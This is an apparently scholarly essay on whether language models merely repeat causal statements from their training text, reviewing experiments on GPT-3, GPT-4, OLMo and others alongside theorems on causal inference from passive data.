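The claim that a language model is a parrot, meaning that it only repeats causal statements, is stronger than the formula, in which nothing corresponds to "only". A network that worked out the effects of interventions from an internal causal model would also give the answers A and minimise training error, so the formula is equally true of it. If a question and its answer occur nowhere in the training text, every possible answer leaves the training error the same, so the formula doesn't predict which one the model will give.

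Zečević and colleagues say that proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta SCM that produced the causal claims in the training text, showing that these claims are the best answers in terms of training error, and showing that language models really give them. They consider the first two steps infeasible or at least "fiendishly difficult", so they tested only the last. This leaves a large gap, because a system with a good causal model would give the same correct answers as one that only repeats causal statements. Their tests measure how well the models of the time answered, but give only indirect evidence of how the models arrived at their answers.

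### Tests on GPT-3, Luminous, OPT and GPT-4

The researchers first tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's OPT, and Luminous, from the German company Aleph Alpha, and later added GPT-4. They asked 36 questions about everyday physics, such as where a ball ends up if somebody puts it on a tilted board above a bucket. Another 20 questions were about chains of up to ten letters, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. A further 15 used the short chains of real and invented things, including the "Quab" and the "Wahrg".

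| Correct answers | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physics | 61% | 11% | 19% | 92% |
| Chains of letters | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Chains of letters, best result with worked examples | 100% | 75% | 80% | not tested |
| Chains of real and invented things | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |
| Chains of real and invented things, best result with worked examples | 73% | 60% | 67% | 100% |

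On the chains of letters, the three older models without help all scored below the 75 per cent they would have got by always answering yes. GPT-3 could not reliably repeat what it had just read. When told that A causes B and B causes C, and asked whether A causes B, it replied that there was not enough information.

The prompts included up to eight worked examples, each with a question, an answer and a short explanation such as "Because X causes Y and Y causes Z, X causes Z." One example raised GPT-3's score from 9 correct answers out of 20 to 17, and with more examples it stayed between 17 and 20. Luminous and OPT scored between 6 and 16 depending on the number of examples, and in some runs they gave the same answer, yes or no, to every question, so their best scores mean little.

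Zečević and colleagues also discount the improvement in GPT-3, arguing that the examples supply the reasoning and the model may only be copying it. But the examples used different letters from the questions, and some of the questions gave the premises in a shuffled order. Applying a method from the examples to new premises is a simple kind of causal derivation. The model isn't recalling a fact, because whether "A causes C" is true depends on the premises given in the question.

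GPT-3's answers to a trick question look more like parroting. When asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, it said the metal was. The researchers then gave it the same claim followed by "is what most people say, but in reality", and it continued that they weigh the same. The added words contain no physics, but people write them before correcting a common mistake, and GPT-3 had evidently learned that a correction follows them.

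GPT-4 did much better, but the researchers warn that it may have been trained on the questions about physics and chains of letters, and they can't check whether it was. An earlier version of their paper was public before OpenAI trained GPT-4, and they had sent the questions to OpenAI's earlier model on terms that let the company use what they sent.

They also asked the models to reproduce six known causal graphs, which requires only recall. They asked about each pair of variables in both directions and in five wordings, for a total of 330 questions. The smallest graph has one arrow, from altitude to temperature. Judging by the scores, GPT-3 gave this arrow under one of the five wordings and no arrow under the other four, although the paper itself uses this relationship as an example of a fact that anybody can read on Wikipedia. Another graph describes a burglar alarm that an earthquake can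 also set off, and two neighbours, John and Mary, who may call when they hear it. GPT-3 averaged 4.6 errors on this graph, more than the four it would have made by answering that no variables were connected. GPT-4 reasonably replied that it did not know who John and Mary were, and the researchers left that graph out of its scores.

They judge GPT-4 to be about as bad at these graphs as GPT-3. That judgment is too harsh when measured by the F₁ score, which is 1 for a model that finds every true arrow and adds no false ones. GPT-4 scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on the other five graphs, and GPT-3 scored between 0.11 and 0.47.

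The most interesting of their tests used a program that could only look up stored causal statements. They took 16,567 pairs of causes and effects from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense knowledge, and wrote sentences stating each pair in both the correct and the reversed direction. An OpenAI model converted every sentence into a list of numbers, so that similar sentences had similar numbers. To decide whether one thing causes another, the program found the most similar stored sentence and answered yes if that sentence stated the correct direction. Overall, it did about as well on the six graphs as GPT-3 did when asked directly. For example, it usually found the arrow from driving style to remaining fuel, because ConceptNet contains the fact that driving causes a lack of fuel.

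A program that looks up similar sentences can therefore match GPT-3 on these graphs, but this does not show that GPT-3 did the same. GPT-4 had a higher F₁ score than the look-up program on all five graphs for which there is a comparison.

### Knowing and understanding

Zečević and colleagues conclude with three reasons for believing that language models are not causal: they learn from text rather than physical measurements, they contain no explicit causal assumptions, and the causal hierarchy theorem rules out causal inference from purely observational data. The third reason is odd, because the point of the meta SCM was to show how text can get around the theorem. The second concerns only how a model stores what it has learned. Zečević and colleagues also object that a language model would need infinite data from a meta SCM that covered everything, but nobody's causal model covers everything.

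The remaining objection is that language models learn only from text. Text gives them what Zečević and colleagues call "knowing", as opposed to the "understanding" that comes from measurements. By their own lenient standard, knowing is enough to make a model causal with respect to a particular question. Their claim that language models *cannot* be causal therefore makes sense only if being causal in general also requires understanding. In a forerunner of the paper, *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022), they had conceded that such models would be "already to an extent causal" if one could blur the distinction between knowing and understanding.

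If understanding just means having learned from measurements, it is a fact about the learner's past, and no test could reveal it. An astronomer who had learned everything from books would lack understanding however good her predictions were. In an appendix, Zečević and colleagues accept that one could not tell knowing from understanding by looking only at outputs. In their conclusion, however, they say that knowing lacks justification and generalisation, and one can test for generalisation.

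The forum essay *Are LLMs on the Path to AGI* similarly argues that a correct counterfactual answer from GPT-4 provides "essentially no evidence either way" about whether anything inside it reasons causally, since GPT-4 may only have learned when people talk about causes from statistical patterns. The argument is nearly right for one familiar question, but much less convincing for thousands of unfamiliar ones, because the model must have some way of producing those answers.

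### A question that a parrot would get wrong

We can test whether a language model only repeats causal statements by asking it causal questions whose answers appear nowhere in its training text but can be worked out from premises in that text or in the question. A model that only repeats statements should do no better than guessing on these questions, though it should do well on questions whose answers are in its training text. A language model that has learned a causal model should beat guessing on both kinds.

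Such a test needs care, because the look-up program found the right answer about driving style and remaining fuel from a similar pair, even though ConceptNet didn't explicitly link the two. A program that only repeats causal statements, but is good at matching similar ones, will get many unstated answers right in this way. To detect this, a test needs questions that resemble familiar ones but have different answers. In Pearl's firing squad example, the prisoner would have died even if the first rifleman had held his fire, because the second would have shot him. Many texts now state this. If we add that the second man's rifle had jammed, the question looks almost the same, but the prisoner would have lived. A tester could invent hundreds of such variations, so that lucky matches could not explain a high score.

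A model that answered questions like these correctly would be doing more than repeating statements. Wrong answers would be consistent with mere repetition but wouldn't prove it, since the model might have lacked a premise or made an arithmetic mistake.

If models rely on repetition, having the relevant statement in their training data should also help them. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares material that models were trained on with material that they were not, and reports that exposure brought "no benefit for causal reasoning". This counts against the view that recall explains the correct answers, but it is not decisive. The models may not have memorised the material, or may have memorised it without being able to use it. Zečević and colleagues could also reply that they called the models *weak* parrots, which fail to repeat much of their training data.

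### Taking away the names

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) defend the parrot hypothesis more quantitatively. They replaced the variable names with X1, X2 and so on in questions from CLadder, a benchmark that supplies the probabilities needed to answer each question. The change should not affect the answers of a model that reasons from the numbers, but a model that relies on what it has read about smoking and cancer should do worse.

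On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8 per cent to 54.2, where guessing would give about 50. The average for nine larger models fell from 64.2 to 57.5. The small models' accuracy fell especially sharply on subjects that attract many causal claims, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points).

One of the questions is whether taking a drug makes freckles more likely. Among patients not assigned to the drug, 18 per cent took it and 30 per cent had freckles. Among those assigned to it, 59 per cent took it and 29 per cent had freckles. If the assignment affects freckles only by getting people to take the drug, then a 41-point rise in drug-taking led to a 1-point fall in freckles, so the answer is no. The model Qwen2.5-14B answered no with 99.5 per cent confidence. After the renaming, it answered yes with 53 per cent confidence. The first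 time, it had probably relied on the implausibility of a drug causing freckles instead of doing the calculation.

This is good evidence that the model did not derive its answer from the numbers, but it does not show that the model repeated a statement. In another example, the same model answered with near certainty that having a sister does not improve a person's cholesterol. Probably few authors have ever written that down. The model seems to have learned from the statements in its training text what generally affects what, including in cases those statements do not cover.

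The renaming also spoiled some of the questions. As printed, the freckles question calls freckles X3 and then asks about the effect on X2, which stands for "treatment". In another, "drinking coffee" becomes "X2 coffee" while the premises still mention people who "drink coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge some bad grammar but doubt that it explains much, because the renaming had no overall effect on CLadder questions about invented things. However, the small models were already doing little better than guessing on those questions, so their accuracy could hardly drop. Their poor performance there supports the parrot hypothesis better than the effect of the renaming does.

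The questions in two other benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, come without a list of variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun with a placeholder. The larger models then lost 30 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE. But nobody can tell from "the X1 fell on the X2" whether the X1 broke, however good their causal model, because the answer depends on whether the X1 was a glass or a cushion.

The models in these comparisons also had to answer without writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, lost only 3 points on CLadder. After reading five worked examples, Qwen2.5-14B scored 72 per cent on the renamed questions about interventions, compared with 64 per cent on the original questions without examples. Yu and Zhou limit their claim to models that get no such help, and they did not test closed commercial models. *CausalityCheck* (2026), which covers 18 models, also finds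 that current models misidentify causal chains and rely on "empirical inference" in complex problems.

### Reasoning in writing

Pietsch argues that language models do more than recombine their training text. They produce word sequences that do not occur in that text, which he takes as a sign that they have inferred general relationships. He cites Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of OpenAI, who regards predicting the next word as a form of data compression that drives a model to learn the laws behind the data. If that is right, training favours a causal model over a collection of statements, because a few general rules take up less space than the many statements that follow from them.

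This reply to the conjecture is plausible, but new sentences are weak evidence for it, since a person can say that smoking causes cancer in new words without adding causal content. Pietsch also claims only that models find causal structure in text, and that this structure matches the world if the training text is well chosen. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, patterns in causal writing match real causes because the writers understood those causes. This explains why repetition succeeds, but not what happens when no writer has covered the case.

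Willig, who co-wrote the parrot paper, has since moved some way towards the other side. In his lecture slides *Beyond Causal Parrots*, Willig (2025) asks whether models that never interact with the world in training can get beyond the first rung of the ladder, and answers that "they can free themselves through deliberate reasoning". He cites experiments by Lampinen and colleagues on passive learning as support. He also asks whether an SCM "knows" that it is causal. Presumably it does not, so it is harder to criticise a language model for lacking the same knowledge.

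Willig also describes a study he co-wrote in which language models shared the human bias of judging a cause to be stronger when it is the middle link of a chain than when it is the common cause of two effects. Hardly any text can state this as a fact, so the models probably learned it from the way people write about causes. The bias is a pattern of causal judgment that a model would not have if it only repeated statements.

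He still distinguishes parroting from understanding, but he now holds that a system that understands can work out when a causal link appears and disappears. He gives the example of a judge who notices that her biased decisions come from tiredness and complicated cases. Knowing that tiredness causes bias is useful to her, but knowing under what conditions it does is more useful. Unlike the requirement that a model learn from physical measurements, this ability could be tested with questions about new conditions.

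It is less clear how much deliberate reasoning the models do. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a model that performed almost as well after researchers removed half of its written reasoning steps. One of the researchers, Weiyan Shi, warned that such steps may have no link to the final answer. If so, sensible-looking steps do not show that the model derived its conclusion from the premises. Babu Shrestha's *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (2025) reports better causal answers from prompts that combine language models with formal reasoning methods, but some of the credit belongs to the people who designed the prompts. A tester can avoid both problems by giving the model no method to copy, ignoring its written steps, and counting how often its answers account for the jammed second rifle.

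## What do theorems say about a learner that never acts?

The causal hierarchy theorem shows that a table of observations almost never determines the effects of interventions. But the theorem applies to a learner with one table, from one population, and no causal assumptions. A learner that reads widely has records from many countries and decades. Conditions differ between them for reasons unrelated to the learner, and some of these differences can take the place of an experiment.

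### An economic boom

Suppose that, in the world where wealth causes both chocolate consumption and Nobel prizes, a boom raises each country's chance of being rich from 1/2 to 3/4 and everything else stays the same. Of 80 countries, 60 are now rich, and 30 of these have high chocolate consumption. Half of those 30 have many prizes, the same share as before. The other 50 countries have low consumption, but 30 of them are rich, so 15 have many prizes. Among countries with low consumption, the share with many prizes has risen from 1/6 to 15/50, or 0.30.

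This is hard to explain if chocolate causes prizes. On that theory, a country with low consumption has a 1/6 chance of winning many prizes. The boom may lead more countries to eat a lot of chocolate, but it shouldn't change that chance for the rest. About 8 of the 50 low-consumption countries should have many prizes, but 15 do.

| Quantity | Before the boom | After it, if wealth causes both | After it, if chocolate causes prizes |
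|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with high chocolate | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Share with many prizes, high-chocolate countries | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share with many prizes, low-chocolate countries | 1/6 | 0.30 | 1/6 |

The theory that prizes cause chocolate consumption fails in the same way, because among countries with few prizes, the share with high consumption also rises from 1/6 to 0.30. The two tables together count against two of the three theories, which a single table could not separate, even though no one intervened on any country's chocolate consumption.

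The argument assumes that the boom did not change how chocolate affects prizes. Someone who thinks chocolate causes prizes could reply that the Nobel committees happened to become more favorable to countries that eat little chocolate in the same years, which raised those countries' chances to 0.30. The two tables don't rule this out. It seems implausible only because of what we already know about Nobel committees.

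The boom also leaves open whether chocolate makes countries rich and wealth then brings prizes, because a change in wealth could alter the relationship between chocolate and prizes in that world too. A fall in the price of chocolate would be more informative. Suppose the price falls in the original world, and 30 of the 40 rich countries now have high consumption, instead of 20. The number of rich countries is still 40 and the number with many prizes is still 20, but both should have risen if chocolate made countries rich and wealth brought prizes. Economists call a variable like the price an instrumental variable. If the price affects prizes only through chocolate, a reader can learn much the same from it as from a trial that assigned chocolate at random.

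### Looking for what stays the same

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this reasoning into a general method. The method needs records from several *environments*, such as different decades or laboratories. The way a target depends on the full set of its direct causes stays the same when something else in the system changes. The method therefore tests every set of candidate causes and discards those whose relationship to the target differs between environments. It returns only the variables that belong to every remaining set.

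With wealth recorded, there are four sets of variables to test for Nobel prizes before and after the boom. The empty set fails because the share of all countries with many prizes went from 1/4 to 3/8. Chocolate alone fails because of the change from 1/6 to 0.30. Wealth alone passes because half of the rich countries and none of the poor ones have many prizes in both periods. Wealth and chocolate together also pass. Only wealth is in both passing sets, so the method identifies it as a direct cause of prizes but does not establish whether chocolate is one.

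Peters and colleagues prove that if each test rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 per cent of the time, then with probability at least 95 per cent every variable the method selects is a direct cause of the target. The guarantee requires that no environment changed the target's own mechanism and, in the main version, that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes. The reader need not know which variables changed. With only one environment, the empty set always passes the test, so the method selects nothing, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem.

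Avoiding false claims is easier than finding all the causes. For linear equations with normally distributed errors, Peters and colleagues show that the method finds every direct cause, given unlimited data, if for each variable other than the target some environment has an intervention on that variable alone. A single extra environment can also be enough if it disturbs all the variables except the target at once.

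The statisticians applied the method to records of other people's experiments, and a language model would also have to learn from records. In these experiments, biologists had switched off one gene after another. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the experiments than in undisturbed cells. After accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the statisticians found no significant difference between the experiments and the undisturbed cells, so the second gene remained a candidate cause of the first.

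Text describes many environments, since authors usually mention when and where things happened. But the division into environments must not depend on the target or its effects, and in text it sometimes does. Journalists may write about a small country's eating habits because it has just won a Nobel prize, in which case the countries in the newspaper archive are there partly because of their prizes. Peters and colleagues also warn that pooling environments makes fewer causes identifiable. Pietsch describes how developers shuffle their training text so that each portion is a mixture of everything. A model can then compare decades only if the passages themselves reveal which decade they are about.

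### Symptoms and diagnoses

With data from enough environments, a learner can even tell which of two variables is the cause. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates part of its argument with hospital patients, whose symptoms lead to diagnoses. Suppose hospitals differ in how common a symptom is and in how their doctors diagnose it, and these two differences are unrelated. Data from enough hospitals can then show that the symptom leads to the diagnosis and not the reverse.

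Doctors base diagnoses on symptoms, so symptoms cause diagnoses. If we know one patient's symptoms and want to predict her diagnosis, the symptoms of a second patient at the same hospital don't help, because they only show how common the symptom is there. If we instead know the first patient's diagnosis and want to guess her symptoms, the second patient's diagnosis does help, because it is a clue to how common the symptom is. If diagnoses caused symptoms, the pattern would be reversed. A reader can therefore tell which causes which by checking which facts about the second patient don't help.

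Guo and colleagues prove that for variables with finitely many values, each causal graph produces its own pattern of useful and useless facts, so unlimited data of this type would identify a single graph. The proof assumes that the order of the records within an environment carries no information, that facts never look useless by coincidence, that no common cause is hidden, and that every mechanism varies between environments. If all hospitals were alike, the two causal directions would fit the data equally well, no matter how many patients there were.

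The method needs many environments. In simulations with two records from each environment, the share of correct answers about two variables reached 100 per cent as the number of environments rose towards 4,000. The simulations used 10,000 environments for graphs of three variables and 100,000 for graphs of four. The researchers say an algorithm that needs less data would be valuable, though they deliberately used only two records from each environment. The assumption that there are no hidden causes may be harder to satisfy. If nobody had recorded wealth, for example, the method's conclusion about whether chocolate leads to prizes or the reverse would not be justified.

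### What a capable agent must contain

These results show what a learner could infer from the data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead work out what an agent that already performs well must have learned.

The agent sees some facts about its surroundings, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best it could have expected. The surroundings are then changed by intervening on one or more variables, or by choosing at random between such interventions, and the agent is told what has changed. The task is assumed to be one where the decision doesn't influence the variables on which the payoff depends, and where some change in the surroundings would make a different decision best.

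Under these assumptions, for almost all tasks, the best decisions across all such changes determine the complete causal graph of the variables that influence the payoff, and all their probabilities. The decisions of an agent with small regret determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack some weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to keep the regret small.

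A bet shows how decisions can give away a causal model. Offer an agent either £70 or a ticket that pays £100 if a certain country has many Nobel prizes. Tell it that with probability q somebody will simply give the country many prizes, and will otherwise make it eat a lot of chocolate. If p stands for P(many prizes | do(chocolate high)), the ticket is worth

£100 × (q + (1 − q)p).

If wealth causes both, p is 1/4 and the ticket is worth £70 when q is 0.6. If chocolate causes prizes, p is 1/2 and the ticket is worth £70 when q is 0.4. An agent that always chooses well switches to the ticket at 0.6 in the first world and at 0.4 in the second. An observer can calculate p by varying q and watching for the switch, without looking inside the agent. The proof uses such switching points to recover the whole model.

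This is somewhat circular, since an agent that makes the right decision after every possible intervention obviously knows about interventions. It is less obvious that decisions about a single payoff reveal all the causal relationships behind it, including those between variables the agent never sees.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the agent came to choose well. The agent would switch at the same point whether it had fed chocolate to several countries, received the value of p from a programmer, or read about somebody else's trial. Richens and Everitt state that their result holds however the agent was trained, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer acting to reading. They add that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. Someone who knows only the original table of 80 countries therefore cannot bet reliably, but could after also reading reports of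 trials that assigned chocolate.

Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests what to test. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who can't make random decisions to see what happens. To do well there, she must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A language model that gave good advice across many such wards would have to know this too. But the theorem requires good decisions after every intervention on every relevant variable, and a high score on a few hundred questions is much less than that. Richens and Everitt expect that one could recover only part of the causal model from an agent that copes with a smaller range of changes.

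### Goals with many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that pursue long sequences of goals. The surroundings have a finite number of states, all of which the agent can see and reach, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability P. The agent can handle goals made up of as many as n steps. Its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate. An observer can then recover every probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

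√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an event has probability 1/2, the estimate of that probability recovered from the behavior of a perfect agent that handles only two steps can be off by as much as 0.71, which makes it useless. With an agent that handles 101 steps and succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model, even if it always acts perfectly.

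The researchers tested this with a simulated system of 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from a record of randomly chosen actions instead of exploring the system itself, which makes it a passive learner with excellent interventional data. As the record got longer, the agent achieved longer goals, and the model that the researchers extracted from its choices became more accurate. The extraction worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen.

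The model Richens and colleagues recover is less than a full causal model. It predicts what follows each of the agent's own actions, but an agent can pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, an agent that controlled only taxes would need to know how each tax affects chocolate consumption and prizes, but not whether consumption and prizes affect each other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. Their proof also requires that the agent see the whole state, which real agents rarely do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims a similar result for agents that see only part of the state.

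### Differences between sentences

Neither theorem explains how next-word prediction could produce a causal model. Pietsch intends his comparison of training with experiments to fill this gap. He has in mind John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that agree in every relevant respect but one, so that any difference in outcome must be due to that one.

In training, the preceding words are the circumstances and the next word is the outcome. In Pietsch's example, a sentence asking for the German word for "dog" is followed by "Hund", and replacing "German" with "French" changes the next word to "chien". A model that ignores this replacement gets one of the sentences wrong, and training adjusts it. Other replacements, such as "token" for "word", leave the answer unchanged, and the model learns to ignore them. The text has to be varied for this to work. If the only sentence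 about German concerned dogs and the only one about French concerned cats, a model could not tell which change had altered the answer.

Mill's method depends on the two cases agreeing in every other relevant respect, which Pietsch calls the homogeneity condition. For a language model, he takes this to mean roughly that the preceding words are enough to determine the probabilities of the next one. This condition on text can hold even when the corresponding condition on the world does not. Suppose many passages give a country's chocolate consumption and its prizes but not its wealth. The word "high" before "chocolate consumption" then makes a difference to what comes next, and a model that learns this will predict the passages as well as possible, even if wealth rather than chocolate brings the prizes.

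Pietsch replies to part of this worry with an example. Suppose that rain makes streets wet, and that people wearing raincoats accompany wet streets in 95 per cent of cases. A model that uses the raincoats will make mistakes that it could avoid by relying on the rain alone, so training should teach it to ignore the raincoats. This seems right for passages that mention the weather. But when a passage mentions only raincoats, the model will predict better if it uses them, and nothing in the training objective penalizes this.

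The method also has difficulty with causal direction. Changing "dry" to "wet" in a description of a street makes the next sentence more likely to mention rain, even though hosing down a street does not cause rain. Pietsch notes that the method works equally well for causal connections and for connections that hold by definition. He considers this an advantage in modelling language, but it is less of an advantage for predicting what would follow an intervention.

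When a passage does say that somebody hosed down the street, or that two countries are equally rich, a model that gets the causes right also predicts better. Pietsch's account therefore gives a plausible mechanism for learning from recorded interventions, but the learner still needs those records.

### A reader with two theories

Two causal theories may still fit after a learner has used every record. Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that would assign a probability to each theory instead of having to pick one. It would revise these probabilities as data came in, and the revised probabilities are called a *posterior*. Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, so it would be a passive learner by design.

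For two theories, Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(data | first theory) / P(data | second theory).

Suppose the first theory is that wealth causes both chocolate consumption and prizes, and the second is that chocolate causes prizes. The original table, which leaves out wealth, is equally probable under both theories, so the fraction is exactly 1 however many countries the table covers. A reader's odds therefore stay the same, whether they began at 9 to 1 in favour of wealth or at even odds.

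The boom changes this, because the 15 successes among the 50 low-chocolate countries are about 15 times as probable if wealth causes both chocolate consumption and prizes as they are if chocolate causes prizes by a fixed mechanism. But suppose a careful reader allows that the mechanism may have changed. She thinks that, if chocolate does cause prizes, there is a one-in-ten chance that low-chocolate countries' probability of winning many prizes moved to exactly 0.30 in the same years. Then data from any number of countries after the boom can shift the odds towards wealth by a factor of at most ten, because this version of the chocolate theory predicts the data as well as the wealth theory does. More data will rule out only the version with a fixed mechanism.

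A divided posterior is better than false confidence, but it doesn't answer the question. One theory gives 1/4 for do(chocolate high) and the other gives 1/2, so with even odds the average is 3/8, which matches neither. The reader's starting odds also matter as much after seeing the data as before. A language model would have to get these odds from other things it has read, such as what people know about chocolate and scientific research. This background may well justify odds of a thousand to one against chocolate, but there may be nothing comparable for two rival theories about an obscure protein.

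### Choosing an experiment

The two theories also predict the same results for some experiments. If somebody gave many prizes to countries at random, a quarter of those countries would have high chocolate consumption under either theory, so the posterior would not change. Assigning chocolate consumption would distinguish the theories. If 5 of 20 countries assigned high consumption later had many prizes, the odds would shift by a factor of about 14 in favour of the wealth theory. If 25 of 100 did, the factor would be about 480,000. A learner can calculate this before anybody runs the trial, so it can recommend the trial even if it cannot run it.

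The choice of experiment can matter more than the number of experiments. For some causal graphs with linear equations, Peters and colleagues prove that a single intervention on the right variable almost always identifies all the direct causes of a target. An intervention on one of the target's effects only rules that variable out as a cause, and an intervention on an unrelated variable doesn't help. An experimenter can look for the right variable and change it, but a learner that only reads depends on someone else having changed it, or on a boom or a fall in prices having changed it by accident. If the price of chocolate has never moved independently and nobody has ever run a trial that assigned people chocolate, the learner can ask for the trial but has no result to read.

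## How much of models' causal knowledge is recall of the training text?

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan gave language models pairs of variable names, such as "altitude" and "temperature", and asked which one causes the other, without showing them any measurements. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, credit this work with showing that GPT-3 and GPT-4 could beat the best statistical methods on several public datasets, although those methods had tables of data.

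One of the datasets was the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which contains measurements of both variables in each pair and a label for the causal direction. Kıcıman and his co-authors also tested for memorisation by giving GPT-4 part of a data table from the collection, and it recovered 61 per cent of the rest. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, take these experiments to show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised all or a large part of the collection.

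This contamination makes the scores hard to interpret. But a model that had never seen the collection could still have got altitude and temperature right, since any textbook on the weather explains the connection. The people who labelled the pairs used the same kind of knowledge. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) justifies the label for this pair by the meteorological fact that temperature falls by roughly one degree for every 100 metres of altitude. It also uses a thought experiment, in which lifting a thermometer with a balloon would change its reading, but heating a place would not raise its altitude. The paper also considers latitude as a confounder. The mountains in the weather stations' data are all in the south, which should make high places warmer, yet they are colder.

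A model that answers from the names therefore draws on the same background knowledge as the labellers. Any wrong label would help distinguish this knowledge from memorisation, because a model that had memorised the collection would repeat the mistake, while one that relied on knowledge of the world should disagree with it.

Yang and colleagues reviewed 39 datasets and tasks for testing causal reasoning and concluded that many can probably be solved by retrieving knowledge. They also found careless questions, such as one that asks for the effect of "He analyzed the composition of the soil" and offers two options, that he discovered many different elements or that "He did it." Asking about one pair of variables at a time can also be ambiguous. If A causes B and B causes C, it is unclear whether a model should say that A causes C, because the graph behind the question has no direct arrow between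 them.

### Counting causal statements

If models rely on recall, they should do better on causal relations that their training text states more often. Outsiders usually can't check this, because developers rarely publish the text. Feng and colleagues used OLMo and BLOOM, whose training texts, Dolma and ROOTS, are public. The versions they tested are small, with about seven billion parameters each.

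They took 1,900 causal relations from ConceptNet, 814 from CauseNet (a collection of causal claims found on the web), and the arrows from six causal graphs on subjects such as diabetes, Arctic sea ice and car insurance. They asked the models about each pair in both directions and searched the training text for "X causes Y". "Smoking causes lung cancer" occurs 13,652 times in Dolma, and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. On average, correct relations were 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

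The researchers then grouped the relations by frequency and calculated each group's average score. For OLMo on the CauseNet relations, the rank correlation between frequency and F₁ score was 0.97, where 1 would mean that every more frequent group did better than every less frequent one. The linear correlation was only 0.32. The two probably differ because the first few mentions help much more than later ones. BLOOM showed a similar pattern on the same relations, with a rank correlation of 0.81 and a linear correlation of 0.07.

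Correlations between group averages make frequency look like a better predictor of any single answer than it is. The counts are also rough, because an exact search misses every paraphrase. A looser search for "lung cancer", "causes" and "smoking" in that order matches sentences saying that lung cancer's causes include smoking, and counts them as claims that lung cancer causes smoking.

A more serious worry is confounding. People write a great deal about smoking and lung cancer because the link is strong and well established. A model might get the link right because many other facts support it, not because one sentence about it appears 13,652 times in the training text.

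Feng and colleagues dealt with this by changing the text. They made up 100 causal relations between things with names like "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted statements of them into 100,000 documents from Dolma, and trained OLMo further on the result. Each relation appeared 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and accuracy rose with each increase in frequency. In another version, each correct relation appeared 1,000 times, alongside up to 1,000 reversed statements or denials. The more of these the text contained, the less often OLMo tended to answer yes to the correct relation.

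So repetition improves recall, and contradiction weakens it. But OLMo could succeed in this experiment only by recall, because nobody could work out from general knowledge what a blaonge causes. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of a model's success on real relations comes from recall.

### Parroting, thin evidence or slow learning?

We can't tell whether a model is a causal parrot from the correlation between frequency and accuracy. A causal parrot would be more accurate about statements that are common in the training text, because it has more chances to pick them up. But any learner would be more accurate about subjects on which there is more evidence, as people are.

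The number of repetitions OLMo needed is more informative. A reader might start with even odds on which of two invented things causes the other, and know that correct causal statements are 12 times as common as incorrect ones. If the statements are independent, one would move the reader's odds to 12 to 1, two to 144 to 1, and three to 1,728 to 1. After ten, the reader would have practically nothing left to learn, but OLMo was still improving between 100 and 1,000.

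Limited evidence cannot explain that improvement. More likely, training changes a model's parameters only slightly with each passage, so the model needs many repetitions before it can reliably reproduce a fact. This means OLMo learns facts slowly, but it doesn't show what the model can do with a fact it has learned.

Suppose the text states a relation 1,000 times and denies it 100 times. A model that repeated these statements in proportion would affirm the relation about 91 per cent of the time. The imaginary reader, who gives a denial the same weight as an assertion, would remain certain and would begin to doubt only when the numbers were nearly equal. In the experiment with denials, OLMo's confidence fell at every step, including from 10 denials to 100. This looks more like repetition than weighing evidence, but a trend over four points is weak support for either.

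Another experiment by Feng and colleagues counts against simple repetition. Rain causes flooding in a city with poor drainage, but light rain may not where the drains are good. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o write circumstances that strengthened or weakened known causal relations, and thirteen people checked them. In one set of relations, GPT-4o answered yes to 69 per cent of the questions without added circumstances, 92 per cent with favourable ones and 27 per cent with unfavourable ones. A model that only repeated "rain causes flooding" would have given the same answer each time. The two small models' answers depended less on the circumstances. With unfavourable ones, OLMo's share of yes answers fell from 65 to 42 per cent, and BLOOM's only from 63 to 60.

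A model could partly do this with looser associations, since texts that mention good drains rarely go on to mention floods. Still, the answer depended on a combination of facts rather than on how often one sentence occurs.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* found that exposure to test material brought no benefit. That finding is compatible with these results because the two studies measured different things. A model's training text may lack a particular passage about smoking but contain the same claim thousands of times elsewhere, and adding the passage would then make little difference.

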